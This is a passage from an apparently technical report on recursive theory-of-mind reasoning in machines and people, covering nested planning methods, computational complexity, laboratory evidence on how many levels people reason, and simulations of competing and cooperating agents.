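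Even a single POMDP is hard to solve. In the two-player tiger game, an agent has three actions and can hear six combinations of growls and creaks, so each step of planning multiplies the number of possible futures by 18, giving 5,832 after three steps. Solving POMDPs over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but unlimited time. No program can solve every POMDP when the number of steps is unlimited.

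One way to save computation is to merge models of a player that lead to the same behaviour. Rathnasabapathy, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz published an exact method for this in 2006, based on "behavioural equivalence". In the tiger problem with one move left, a player opens the left door if she thinks the chance that the tiger is behind it is less than 0.1, opens the right door if she thinks that chance is more than 0.9, and otherwise listens. Her infinitely many possible beliefs therefore fall into three groups, and a machine can predict her actions with no loss of accuracy by storing one probability for each group. But it has to solve her decision problem to find the boundaries between them, and longer plans divide her beliefs into more groups.

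Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz's interactive particle filter replaces an exact belief with a random sample of possibilities, called particles. For one agent in the tiger problem, half of the particles start with the tiger on the left and half with it on the right. After a growl on the left, the filter gives the "left" particles a weight of 0.85 and the others 0.15. It then draws a new sample in proportion to the weights, so about 85 per cent of the new particles have the tiger on the left. In the nested version, each particle also contains a belief the other agent might hold, which is itself a set of particles. The filter predicts the other agent's action from that belief, samples what she might observe and runs itself one level down to update her belief.

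The particle filter makes complicated beliefs manageable but introduces sampling error. For example, an unlikely kind of person may end up with no particles at all. Computation still grows exponentially with depth because each particle needs its own sample of particles at the level below. With 100 particles per sample, three levels need a million. The filter also doesn't reduce the number of possible futures, so Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz sample likely observations for the agents at every level when they build the tree of future steps.

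Nested Monte Carlo tree search extends sampling by building the tree from simulated runs, running more simulations of actions that have scored well so far. To predict the other agent, it runs a similar search from that agent's point of view, and so on down to level 0. The search can stop at any time with a usable answer, but its estimates are poor for parts of the tree it has rarely visited, and every level needs its own simulations.

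Hoang and Low (2013), in *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions*, avoid the exponential growth by solving a different problem, a nested MDP, in which both agents can see the true state of the world and so have no hidden beliefs about it. The level-0 agent assumes that the other acts at random. An agent at level k assumes that the other reasons at some level below k, with a given probability for each. Each agent has only one policy per level, so the machine can compute each policy once and reuse it. The total computing time is O(kh|S|²), where h is the number of steps in the plan and |S| is the number of states, so it grows roughly linearly with depth.

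Hoang and Low use the nested MDP only to predict the other agent, so the machine can still be uncertain about the world. They proved for level 0 that this approximation changes the estimated values of the other agent's actions very little if that agent can observe and act almost without error. However, the approximation would fail badly in the word game, because the modelled person would assume that the system already knows her target and would have no reason to steer it.

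Another option is to do most of the computation in advance. In *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, Jha, Le and colleagues (2023) train a neural network at each level to propose likely explanations of what an agent does. The machine then checks only those proposals against the full model. In one of their tests, a simulated agent called Alice tries to put two of ten blocks together while another, Bob, tries to help or hinder her without knowing which two she wants. An observer has to infer Bob's aim from both agents' moves. The 45 possible pairs of blocks and Bob's two possible aims make 90 combinations.

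The method was about as accurate with six proposals as with all 90 combinations. In a driving simulation, it needed nine of 72 combinations. The network that predicted Alice's goal was right only about 17 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent expected by chance, but the check against the full model removed most of the bad predictions. The reduction in computation depends on training the networks beforehand on simulated agents, and Jha and colleagues tested the method only up to level 2. Using few proposals also gave a less accurate estimate of how uncertain the machine should be.

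### Training one level at a time

Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, dispense with explicit nested beliefs altogether. Their test is a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which two players have to settle on one of three salads without talking. They train the agents in stages:

1. They write several level-0 agents by hand, which do not model their partner.
2. They train level-1 agents with these fixed partners, so that the level-1 agents learn to adapt.
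3. They freeze the level-1 agents and train a level-2 agent with them. It does not know in advance which partner it has.

The final agent summarises the interaction so far in a list of numbers and acts on that list, with no recursive calculation during play. Each extra level adds another round of training. Freezing the partners also prevents the common failure of two agents developing private signals as they learn together. Pairs that had learned together succeeded every time with each other, but only 18.75 per cent of the time with new partners.

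Biswas and colleagues found that the level-1 agents learned to wait and see which salad their partner chose. The level-2 agent learned to choose first and did so in about 80 per cent of episodes. It succeeded 82 per cent of the time with adaptive partners it had not trained with, compared with 63 per cent for the same architecture trained only with fixed partners. Five other architectures also improved under nested training. However, the adaptive partners were level-1 agents from the same training procedure with different random seeds, so the test favoured an agent trained with that kind of partner.

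A study with 25 people is a better test because nobody had trained them to behave like level-1 agents. Teams with the NestRL agent delivered a dish in 79.6 per cent of episodes, against 52.0 per cent for teams with PACE, an earlier method for adapting to partners. The two agents differed in architecture as well as training, and no level-3 agent took part, so the study supports training with adaptive partners but does not show which depth is best. The method also provides no readable estimate of the person's beliefs, and it relies on people adapting roughly as the simulated partners do.

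### Does the cost come from the nesting?

Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2018) found in *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* that the depth of reasoning is not itself a source of intractability, although the figure of 1,000 models makes it look like one. They study the problem of determining whether a statement such as "Ann believes that Bob believes it is raining" is true after a series of updates that agents may perceive differently. The inputs are the statement, the updates and a description of which situations each agent initially considers possible. This problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves all cases in a reasonable time.

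A hard problem can become easy when some feature of it stays small. Finding the shortest route through many cities is hard in general, for example, but much easier if nearly all of them lie on a circle. Van de Pol and colleagues look for such features by varying seven parameters:

- the number of agents
- the number of basic facts
- the length of the statement
- the order of the statement, meaning how many beliefs are nested in it
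- the number of updates
- the largest number of alternative events in one update
- the size of the largest condition for an event to occur

Keeping both the number of updates and the number of alternatives per update small makes the problem tractable. Each update can multiply the number of possible situations by the number of alternatives, so ten updates with three alternatives each can turn one situation into 59,049. Limiting the order of beliefs does not make the problem tractable, because each extra layer of belief in the statement requires only one more pass through the list of situations, like another lookup in a table of types.

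This is compatible with the growth in interactive POMDPs. If M is 1, then M^l is 1 at every depth, and Hoang and Low's method takes little computation for a similar reason. The number of models grows exponentially with depth when each level adds several new candidates. Still, van de Pol and colleagues' problem leaves out probabilities and the choice of actions, which account for much of the computation in an interactive POMDP. Their result means that limiting the order is not enough to make theory of mind tractable, and a designer who wants a faster system may gain more by reducing the number of candidates per level.

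Their logic puts no fixed limit on the depth of the agents' beliefs. Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd (2026), in *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*, build such limits into the agents. In one of their examples, a listener hears a lie she cannot understand because it requires deeper reasoning than she is capable of.

### Data

A faster computer would not help with the shortage of data. A yes or no answer carries at most one bit, which is enough to halve a list of equally likely possibilities. Singling out one of 1,000 equally likely models of the person therefore takes about ten bits. In a session of fifteen answers, that leaves at most about five bits for finding her target, enough to pick one word out of 32. Real answers carry less than one bit, since people make mistakes and some questions have predictable answers.

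The machine can average the predictions of all the candidate models, weighted by their current probabilities, without identifying the right one. If we measure the loss on each answer as the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the machine gave it, a 50:50 guess loses one bit. Averaging over 1,000 initially equally weighted candidates then loses at most ten bits more, over the whole session, than knowing the right model from the start. This is negligible over 10,000 answers, but over fifteen it comes to two thirds of a bit per answer, so the guarantee is hardly better than guessing.

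The theorems about the grain of truth guarantee even less in a short session. Leike and colleagues suggest a starting belief that gives a strategy a weight of 2⁻ⁿ if the shortest program that describes it is n bits long. If n is 1,000, the same bound allows a loss of 1,000 bits before the predictions become good.

The number of answers needed to tell two models apart depends on how much their predictions differ. For "wood", when the target was "violin", the passive model gave "yes" a probability of 0.2 and the active model gave it 0.8. If every question separated them that well, about four answers would favour the right model by 20 to 1. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, it would take about 140. Both figures assume that the machine already knows the target, but in practice it has to infer the target from the same answers.

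Some levels cannot be told apart at all. The person who wanted to mislead the machine about the prize could only follow her hint or reverse it, however many levels she used. Merging equivalent models would save computing time here but could not reveal which level she was using.

Jha and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their simulations. When their method evaluated more hypotheses, it tended to find others that explained the behaviour equally well. In a driving test with one inattentive driver, raising the number of proposals to a quarter of all the hypotheses slightly lowered the accuracy of the method's predictions. Its estimate of its uncertainty improved, because several explanations fit the observed behaviour.

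If a designer fixes the person's level of reasoning in advance, the machine can use the whole session to learn what she wants, rather than using some of her answers to estimate her level. But it will misinterpret anyone who reasons at a different level.

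## How many levels people use

A designer who wants to fix a person's level in advance needs to know how deeply people usually reason about one another. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory games played for small sums of money. Researchers estimate depth by comparing people's choices with those an idealised player would make at each level.

### Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy

In a game economists call the beauty contest, everyone in a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers guess which faces other readers will find prettiest.

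In the level-k model, a level-0 player follows a simple rule without reasoning about anyone, and a level-k player chooses the best response to the others, assuming they are at level k−1. If level-0 players pick at random, their average is 50, so a level-1 player picks two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to pick 33.3 and picks 22.2, and a level-3 player picks 14.8. As the level rises, the guesses approach 0, the only Nash equilibrium.

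Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, give each player a more realistic belief. Their level-k player thinks that the others are spread over all the levels below hers, and she knows how common those levels are relative to each other. If f(h) is the true share of players at level h, she believes that the share is

g(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)]

for each level h below k, and zero for her own level and above. The shares follow a Poisson distribution, f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!, where τ is the average level. Each level's share is τ/k times that of the level before, so high levels quickly become rare, as one would expect if each step of reasoning takes up more working memory. With τ = 1.5, 22 per cent of players are at level 0, 33 per cent at level 1, 25 per cent at level 2, 13 per cent at level 3 and 7 per cent higher.

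A level-2 player then expects 40 per cent of the others to be at level 0 and 60 per cent at level 1. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and picks 26.7, whereas in the level-k model she would pick 22.2.

| Level | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | random, average 50 | random, average 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
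| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |

The guesses in the right-hand column never fall below about 22, however high the level. Someone who guesses 15 is at level 3 in the level-k model, but in the cognitive hierarchy she can only be a level-0 player who happened to pick 15. A level-10 player in the level-k model thinks that everyone else is at level 9, which is badly wrong. In the cognitive hierarchy, her beliefs are close to the truth and almost the same as a level-9 player's, so she gains almost nothing from the extra step. Despite these differences, Camerer and colleagues report that the two models fit the data about equally well.

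Real groups usually average between 20 and 35 in this game. The median estimate of τ across 24 data sets from the game was 1.61, and values between 1 and 2 account for results from nearly 100 games of various kinds. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* reports that later experiments also found level 1 to be the most common, followed by level 2. *Experimental Evidence on Iterated Reasoning in Games* notes that levels above 3 are rare.

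If the same group plays repeatedly, its average guess moves towards 0, but players are not necessarily reasoning more deeply. A player who saw an average of 30 last time and expects it again needs only one step of reasoning to arrive at 20.

The cognitive hierarchy model predicts poorly when only two people play. The lower number is then always closer to two thirds of the average, so 0 can never lose, and the model predicts that anyone who reasons at least one step will pick it. With τ = 1.5, that would be 78 per cent of players. People pick 0 more often in pairs than in threes, but much less often than the model predicts, apparently because some miss a best response that takes only one step to find.

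### What counts as level 0

A guess alone doesn't determine a player's level, because the level also depends on where the reasoning started. A guess of 20 is about level 2 if level-0 players average 50, but only about level 1 if they average 33, perhaps because they stop after working out two thirds of 50. If the reasoning starts from 100, the highest possible number, the same guess is about level 4.

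Camerer and colleagues call random choice a placeholder. Like the no-information model in an interactive POMDP, it has the technical advantage that a single odd choice cannot rule out every possibility. But people's ideas of what an unthinking player does may differ considerably from game to game, a worry that *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* also raises. According to *Eye Movements in Strategic Choice*, estimates typically find few players at level 0. If so, researchers mostly have to infer the level-0 rule from the choices of people responding to it, which they also use to estimate depth.

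### Learning how the other player reasons

People who play a game only once have to guess how deeply the others reason, but repeated play gives them evidence. In *Game Theory of Mind*, Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008) had six people hunt in a maze with one of two computer partners at a time. A rabbit was worth ten points to whoever caught it. A stag was worth twenty points to each hunter, but they could catch it only by closing in from both sides. One partner went after rabbits unless both hunters were already near the stag, and the other chased the stag even from far away. Each person played 40 rounds, switching between the two partners.

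Yoshida and colleagues compared models in which people kept to one level throughout with models in which people inferred their partner's level and played one above it. The second kind fitted much better. In the best of these models, people could recognise partners up to "order 5". This is fourth order in this report's terms, because the researchers call a player who ignores the other's goals first-order rather than zeroth-order.

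The experiment is good evidence that people adjust to a partner, but weak evidence that they work through four nested attributions to do so. The stag-chasing partner was programmed at order 5 and the other at order 1, so people only needed to tell these two apart. In a simpler simulated version of the hunt, all strategies from order 4 upwards were nearly identical. Yoshida and colleagues also point out that a player who does not reason about others at all would behave the same way if she cared enough about her partner's points.

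Researchers have also fitted interactive POMDPs to people's choices. *Modeling Human Recursive Reasoning* (Doshi, Qu and colleagues, 2012) reports that people reasoned at the first or second level in games where one player's gain need not be the other's loss. In simpler games where one player's gain is always the other's loss, most people acted at the second level. *Modeling Deep Strategic Reasoning by Humans in Competitive Games* (Qu, Doshi and Goodie, 2012) models people's choices in longer competitive games, where those choices were consistent with three levels of reasoning.

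Qu and colleagues changed the standard interactive POMDP in two ways to allow for human error. They made the probability of each action proportional to e^(β × value), where β is a rationality parameter. At β = 0 the player chooses at random, and as β grows she picks the best action more often. They also weakened the Bayesian update by raising the likelihood of each observation to a power γ. A γ of 1 gives the ordinary update, but in their fullest model the estimates of γ for the three groups of participants ranged from 0.05 to 0.22.

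These values of γ are very low. Suppose that each move the opponent makes is four times as likely under one model of her as under another. A perfect Bayesian who starts with even odds favours the right model by more than 20 to 1 after three moves. With γ = 0.16, each move shifts the odds by a factor of only about 1.25, so passing 20 to 1 takes fourteen moves.

With these changes, the nested model predicted participants' scores well. Against the most sophisticated opponents, its mean squared error was 0.0009, compared with 0.0082 for a version of fictitious play, which tracks only how often the opponent has made each move. But the researchers fitted the parameters separately to each group, and the scores were group results, so they do not show how many steps any one person took.

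### Rock-paper-scissors against different levels

The largest of these experiments, reported in *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* (Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues, 2026), had 553 people play versions of rock-paper-scissors. Nobody can exploit a player who chooses at random, but people are bad at choosing at random. Suppose Ben has been playing paper a lot. At level 0, he plays paper again. At level 1, Ann expects paper and plays scissors. At level 2, Ben expects scissors and plays rock. At level 3, Ann expects rock and plays paper.

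The researchers' model, called CHASE (for Cognitive Hierarchy Assessment), makes three calculations in each round:

1. It updates a score for each of the opponent's moves: A(a) becomes A(a) + α(I − A(a)), where I is 1 for the move she just made and 0 for the others. If all three scores start at one third and α is 0.3, a play of paper raises paper to 0.53 and lowers the others to 0.23.
2. It works out what an opponent at each level would probably do, starting from the recent moves of one player or the other and applying one best response per level, with some random error.
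3. It compares these predictions with what the opponent actually did and updates the probability of each level by Bayes' rule.

The player then responds to a prediction that averages over the levels, as in a cognitive hierarchy.

Buergi and colleagues tested several level-0 rules: tracking how often someone makes each move, tracking which moves have won, and combinations of the two. Tracking frequency did best, clearly against computer opponents but less decisively against people.

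In the main test of depth, 86 participants played against computer opponents that stayed at level 0, 1 or 2 for 40 rounds at a time. The participants believed they were playing other people and did not know when an opponent's level had changed. More than 95 per cent adapted to some extent, and about 80 per cent adapted successfully to all three levels. The maximum level estimated with the model was 3 for 79 per cent of them. Participants scored lower against deeper opponents, but still above chance.

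This is deeper than people usually go in one-off games, and since no opponent was above level 2, nobody had a reason to go beyond level 3. But the level-3 move is easy to find without much reasoning. When three moves beat each other in a circle, three best responses lead back to the first move, so Ann at level 3 plays Ben's favourite. She might discover by trial and error that copying him works. Two results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. CHASE predicted people's choices better than several simpler learning rules did, and people took longer over moves that the model assigned to higher levels. However, these results come from only one kind of game, and most of the players came from a university's participant pool.

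### Practice and feedback

*What Eye Movements Can Tell about Theory of Mind* (Meijering, van Rijn and colleagues, 2012) used a game called Marble Drop, in which two players take turns opening trapdoors to steer a marble into one of four bins. The first player can send it into bin A or let it roll on. The second can then send it into B or let it roll on to the first player, who chooses between C and D. Each bin has a different value for each player.

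Suppose the first player ranks the bins B, C, A, D and the second ranks them D, B, A, C. The first player wants B. The second player would prefer D, but she can predict that he would choose C over D at the end. She likes B better than C, so she will stop the marble at B. He should therefore let it roll on. To see this, he has to consider what she thinks he will do, which is second-order reasoning if we count intentions as well as beliefs.

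After 20 training games that gradually became harder, 23 psychology students chose correctly about 90 per cent of the time. They tended to start from the first decision, look ahead, and jump back when they noticed that a better bin might have been available earlier. Their eye movements fitted this method better than the quickest one, which is to start from the last decision and work back. The students' method also requires remembering more possibilities at once.

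People do much worse when they have to work out the same kind of reasoning from a table of numbers. In *Learning in Interactive Decision-Making*, Zonca, Del Mauro and colleagues (2025) designed 75 games in which a participant picks one of three rows and a computer picks one of three columns. The two choices together determine what each earns. In the one-step games, one row is best for the participant whatever the computer does. In the two-step games, one column is best for the computer whatever the participant does, and the participant has to find that column and pick the best row in response. In the three-step games, one of the participant's rows is always worse than another. The computer chooses its best column on the assumption that the participant will avoid that row, and the participant has to work out which column that is and respond to it.

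The analysis covered 230 students, who each played 45 of the games. Before any feedback, about three quarters of choices were right in one-step games and somewhat over half in two-step games. In three-step games, between a fifth and a quarter were right, which is worse than the one in three expected from random choice. Students with better working memory chose correctly in 18 per cent of these games, compared with 27 per cent for those with worse working memory. Most students were probably using a shorter method that led them to the wrong row.

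Feedback changed this within a session averaging a little over an hour. After 15 three-step games in which they saw the computer's choice, students got 50 per cent of new games right, up from 22 per cent. Nearly all of the gain came from students who had scored high on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people check an answer that first seems right. Their scores on the games rose from 19 to 77 per cent, while the other students' rose from 24 to 33 per cent. Students who played without feedback did not improve.

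The students learned a procedure rather than a general habit of thinking further ahead. They had to click on a payoff to see it, so the researchers could record the order in which they looked. After feedback on one kind of game, students searched every kind of game in the same way. This sometimes helped. Practice on one-step games raised success in three-step games from 26 to 46 per cent. But among students with high reflection scores who had practised on two-step games, success in three-step games fell from 24 to 11 per cent.

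Some economists treat depth of reasoning as a choice. *Assessing Actual Strategic Behavior to Construct a Measure of Strategic Ability* describes a model by Alaoui and Penta in which a player's depth depends on her abilities and the stakes. Zonca and colleagues note that ability does set some limit, because a fair number of people fail to reason more deeply even when they know their opponent is sophisticated.

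### Stories, memory and syntax

People can follow more layers of belief in a story than they normally use in a game. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) reviews the literature and reports that children usually master second-order stories between five and seven, and that adults may reliably manage four orders. It is easier to follow what Alice thinks Bob thinks Carol thinks than what I think you think I think, because the second requires the listener to keep track of several versions of the same two people.

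A storyteller also supplies the chain of beliefs, so the listener only has to keep track of it, while a player in a game has to realize that a chain matters, build it, and use it to make a choice. Because the tasks differ, people can follow four orders of belief in a story and still use two steps of reasoning in a game. The results from games are the better guide for a machine that has to predict what people do.

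Memory seems to be part of what limits people in both. Arslan, Hohenberger and Verbrugge (2017), in *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind*, told stories to 89 Turkish children aged four to eight. In one, Murat puts chocolate in a drawer, and Ayla moves it to a toy chest without noticing that Murat is watching through the window. The children had to say where Ayla thinks Murat will look for the chocolate.

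The best predictor of the children's answers was a memory test in which they judged whether sentences were true while remembering the last word of each. Repeating lists of words was a much poorer predictor. Children who understood sentences such as "the sheep that is pushing a monkey that is pushing a sheep" also tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.33 among the younger ones. That correlation disappeared once the researchers accounted for scores on the first memory test, so understanding these sentences and answering the questions may both depend on the ability to process several pieces of information in order.

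The evidence for adults is similar. Arslan and colleagues describe an experiment by McKinnon and Moscovitch in which young adults did well on second-order stories when they had no other task. When they also had to do a memory task, they did worse on second-order stories than on first-order ones. But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because it did not predict who learned from feedback in the experiment with tables of numbers.

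Embedding is limited in language too. *The Flatland Fallacy* (Jolly and Chang, 2018) reports that clauses nested inside each other, as in "a car the man the woman the boy saw drove fast", rarely go beyond two levels in speech or three in writing. But children can follow nursery rhymes like "This Is the House That Jack Built", which add one clause after another at the end. As with beliefs, the form of the embedding affects how much of it people can follow.

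### When a few levels are not enough

Bolander and colleagues designed a game in which stopping after a few levels is expensive. Two coworkers arrive ten minutes apart, at times between 8:10 and 9:10, and each knows only her own arrival time. If both arrive before 9:00, they want to meet in the canteen. If either arrives at 9:00 or later, both should go to their offices. Each player starts with $10. Meeting in the canteen costs about a cent and both going to their offices about twice that, but ending up in different places costs up to $9.21, depending on how confident the player said she was.

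Someone who arrives at 8:50 can't be sure that both are in time, because her colleague may arrive at 9:00. If she arrives at 8:40, she knows that both are in time, but her colleague may arrive at 8:50 and not know this. Arriving ten minutes earlier adds one level of shared knowledge, much as each message does in the electronic mail game, but no arrival time is early enough for common knowledge.

Suppose the two colleagues agree to go to the canteen only if they arrive by 8:30. If one arrives at 8:30 and the other at 8:40, they end up in different places. Any other cutoff has the same problem, so the only safe rule is never to go to the canteen. Two players who follow this rule for ten rounds keep $9.80 each.

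None of the 802 participants came close to this. The 680 who played online for money kept $2.36 on average, and only 14 per cent of pairs finished ten rounds with any money left. About half of the players who arrived at 8:50 went to the canteen, as did about 90 per cent of those who arrived at 8:40 and nearly everyone who arrived earlier. Players distinguished between knowing that they were in time themselves and knowing that both were, but further levels of shared knowledge made little difference to their choices. They also did not find the safe rule after losing money.

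People who went to the canteen may have understood the argument but doubted that their colleague did. That would have made their choice sensible, because a player who chose the office at 8:40 would have missed her colleague about three times in four, given what others did at 8:30 and 8:50. But most people had evidently not followed the reasoning to its end. Bolander and colleagues also asked what time would be safe if the two could agree on one beforehand, which removes the doubt about the colleague. About three quarters said a time between 8:30 and 8:50, and fewer than 4 per cent said there was none.

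A machine that had done so would sit alone in its office, like the player in the electronic mail game who still chooses A after seventeen messages. It could help only by getting both sides to adopt the safe rule, for example by announcing it.

### Choosing a level for a machine's model

Level 1 or 2 is a reasonable guess for a stranger's first session, but it would be a mistake to make that the maximum. Many people reached higher levels after 15 games with feedback or a few rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that reasoned more deeply. A designer could start with weights on the levels like those in the cognitive hierarchy model, then adjust them based on the person's choices, as far as a short session allows.

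If the simple bandit in the word game is level 0, the person who steers it is level 1, which is well within the usual range. To steer it, she also needs to know how the bandit picks its questions and perhaps to plan several questions ahead, and none of these games tests those skills. If she works out that a level-2 machine is correcting for her steering and adjusts to that, she is level 3. Few people start at level 3, but someone who uses the same system every day might reach it with practice.

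## What an extra level is worth

A machine that reasons one step further than a person may predict her better, but it may also credit her with reasoning she never did. Researchers can measure which effect is larger in simulations, where they can set each agent's order of reasoning exactly, which they can't do with people. A group at the University of Groningen has simulated competition, cooperation and negotiation, and the value of an extra order differs a good deal across the three settings.

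### Competition

De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, used four games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss:

- rock-paper-scissors
- elemental rock-paper-scissors, with five moves, each of which loses to exactly one other
- rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, with five moves, each of which loses to two others
- Limited Bidding, in which each player has five tokens numbered 1 to 5 and plays one per round, and the higher token wins the round

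Nobody can exploit a random player in any of these games, so theory of mind helps only against an opponent whose moves follow a pattern. The zeroth-order agent in these simulations expects the opponent to repeat her most frequent recent moves. The first-order agent considers what the opponent would expect it to do, given its past moves, and predicts her reply to that.

An agent can reason at any order up to its maximum, so it keeps a confidence between 0 and 1 for each order above zero to decide which to trust. Suppose an agent expects, from its opponent's past moves, a 50 per cent chance of rock, 30 per cent of paper and 20 per cent of scissors. It would then play paper. But its first-order reasoning predicts that the opponent will play paper, and its confidence in that reasoning is 0.9. It keeps a tenth of its original belief and puts the other nine tenths on paper, which gives 5, 93 and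 2 per cent, so it plays scissors.

If she does play paper, his confidence moves towards 1, and the learning speed is the fraction of the remaining gap that it closes. At a learning speed of 0.6, his confidence rises from 0.9 to 0.96. If the prediction had been wrong, it would have fallen to 0.36. An agent gains confidence in a higher order only when that order predicts correctly and every lower order above zero predicts incorrectly. This makes the agent less likely to overestimate the opponent.

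De Weerd and colleagues set agents against opponents one order below them, at many combinations of learning speeds.

| Game | First order against zeroth | Second against first | Third against second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | wins nearly every round if both learn fast | slightly smaller advantage | small advantage, and can lose to a slow learner |
| Elemental version | clear advantage | clear advantage | small advantage |
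| Lizard-Spock version | smaller advantage | can lose if it learns slowly | does well only if the opponent learns slowly |
| Limited Bidding | clear advantage | clear, but lower by 0.13 on a scale from −1 to 1 | above 0.1 only if the opponent never learns |

Fourth order added almost nothing. In the three versions of rock-paper-scissors, the winner was mostly whichever agent learned faster.

The elemental version has five moves, which gives a third-order agent a new move to find, but the agent's advantage was still small. This rules out the explanation that third order did poorly because a game with three moves left it no new move.

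The better explanation is that the second-order opponent becomes erratic. Both agents begin by acting on their records. They start to rely on first-order predictions when they notice that these are correct, and then move up to second order in the same way. At that point, all the second-order opponent's predictions of the third-order agent fail, so she loses confidence in them and goes back to relying on her record. When the third-order agent adjusts to exploit this, she recognises what he is doing and moves up again. He could easily beat an opponent who stayed at second order, but she keeps changing levels.

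The result therefore depends partly on how these agents choose between orders. They also always play the move they think best, which makes them easier to predict than people. Further experiments by de Weerd and colleagues suggested that in a game as simple as rock-paper-scissors, remembering more of the opponent's past moves helps more than modelling her mind. In Limited Bidding, however, theory of mind had benefits that memory did not provide.

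### Cooperation without talking

The players in the Tacit Communication Game want the same outcome but cannot talk. Each has a token in the middle of a three-by-three grid, and only the Sender knows where both tokens should end up. He moves first, and his route is his only message to the Receiver. She then moves, and both learn only whether they succeeded. People are good at this game. *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2015) cites an experiment in which pairs succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time when their tokens had the same shape.

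Simulated agents with no theory of mind do worse than chance at this communication game. Suppose the Sender moves right, up, left and left to tell the Receiver to go to the top right corner, and she goes to the middle right square instead. A zeroth-order Sender only learns which response follows each route, so he concludes that this route sends her to the middle right. But a zeroth-order Receiver concludes that the route means any square except the middle right. On average, such a pair fails 771 times before it has succeeded with all 56 possible arrangements, about three times as many failures as chance would produce.

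A first-order Receiver avoids this misunderstanding. She realises the Sender now expects the same route to send her to the middle right, so she goes there the next time he uses it.

De Weerd and colleagues ran the game with two kinds of Sender. One prefers the shortest route that he thinks will work. The other prefers the shortest one that he thinks will work and that also crosses the Receiver's target square. People behave more like the second kind.

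| Sender's order | Receiver's order | Failures with the shortest route | Failures with a route across the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 771 | 776 |
| 0 | 1 | 49 | 7 |
| 0 | 2 | 290 | 109 |
| 1 | 0 | 221 | 225 |
| 1 | 1 | 139 | 85 |
| 1 | 2 | 108 | 13 |
| 2 | 0 | 258 | 249 |
| 2 | 1 | 52 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 144 | 0 |

With the shortest routes, the best pair is a zeroth-order Sender and a first-order Receiver, and more theory of mind on either side makes the pair worse. The benefit also depends on the role. Adding one order of theory of mind to a pair of zeroth-order agents cuts the failures to 49 if the Receiver gets it, but only to 221 if the Sender does.

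Second-order reasoning becomes valuable when the Sender's route crosses the target, because he can then check how a first-order Receiver would interpret it. The route right, up, left, left could mean either the middle right or the top right square, so he picks up, right, left, left instead. She understands this route the first time she sees it, because a shorter one would have served for any square it crosses other than the top right. This works only because both agents assume the same convention, which the researchers gave them and which a person and a machine that have just met may not share.

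### Matching a partner's order

Two cooperating agents can also fail because they reason in the same way. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, using agents built on the language model Llama 3.3. In the simplest test, two agents each choose A or B fifteen times. Each gets 5 points when their choices differ and nothing when they match, so each can score at most 75. They start from a round in which they chose the same letter.

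When each agent could see only its partner's previous choice, every pair one order apart scored 75, and every other pair scored 0. To see why, suppose both agents have just chosen A. A zeroth-order agent switches to B, while a first-order agent expects its partner to switch and so stays with A. Their choices now differ, and can keep differing in later rounds. But two zeroth-order agents both switch and keep switching together, and two first-order agents both stay with A.

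A second-order agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches, as a zeroth-order agent does. This game therefore can't distinguish order 0 from order 2, and a "matched" pair is one where one agent moves and the other waits. Biswas and colleagues trained cooking agents that learned a similar arrangement.

Matching still mattered in less artificial tasks. When two agents had to get past each other in a narrow grid, matched pairs took seven or eight steps, while mismatched pairs almost always reached the 30-step limit. In a version of Overcooked with a 100-step limit, matched pairs took 44 to 51 steps on average to deliver a soup, and mismatched pairs took 84 to 100. In the game with two letters, mismatched pairs did a little better when they could see running totals of each other's choices, but still averaged no more than 22 points.

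Since an agent usually doesn't know its partner's order, Mu and colleagues built one that estimates it:

1. The agent runs three imaginary partners, of orders 0, 1 and 2, and each predicts the real partner's next action.
2. It picks one of these predictions, favouring imaginary partners that have been right before.
3. It chooses the action that fits best with that prediction.
4. It sees what the real partner does and updates the record of each imaginary partner.

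One version, called Follow-the-Leader, always uses the imaginary partner with the fewest mistakes so far. The other, Hedge, picks a partner at random according to weights, and each mistake cuts that partner's weight to about 37 per cent of its previous value. After one round in which only one of the three was wrong, Hedge would pick that partner with a probability of about 16 per cent and each of the others with about 42 per cent.

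Both versions scored between 70 and 75 points in the letter game with partners of fixed order. Follow-the-Leader scored 0 with a copy of itself, presumably because both copies revised their estimates in the same way and kept making the same choice. Hedge's random picks break this symmetry, and two copies of Hedge scored 68 on average, or 64 with running totals. Pairing a program with a copy of itself is the more relevant test for a machine that works with a person, because the person will probably be adapting too.

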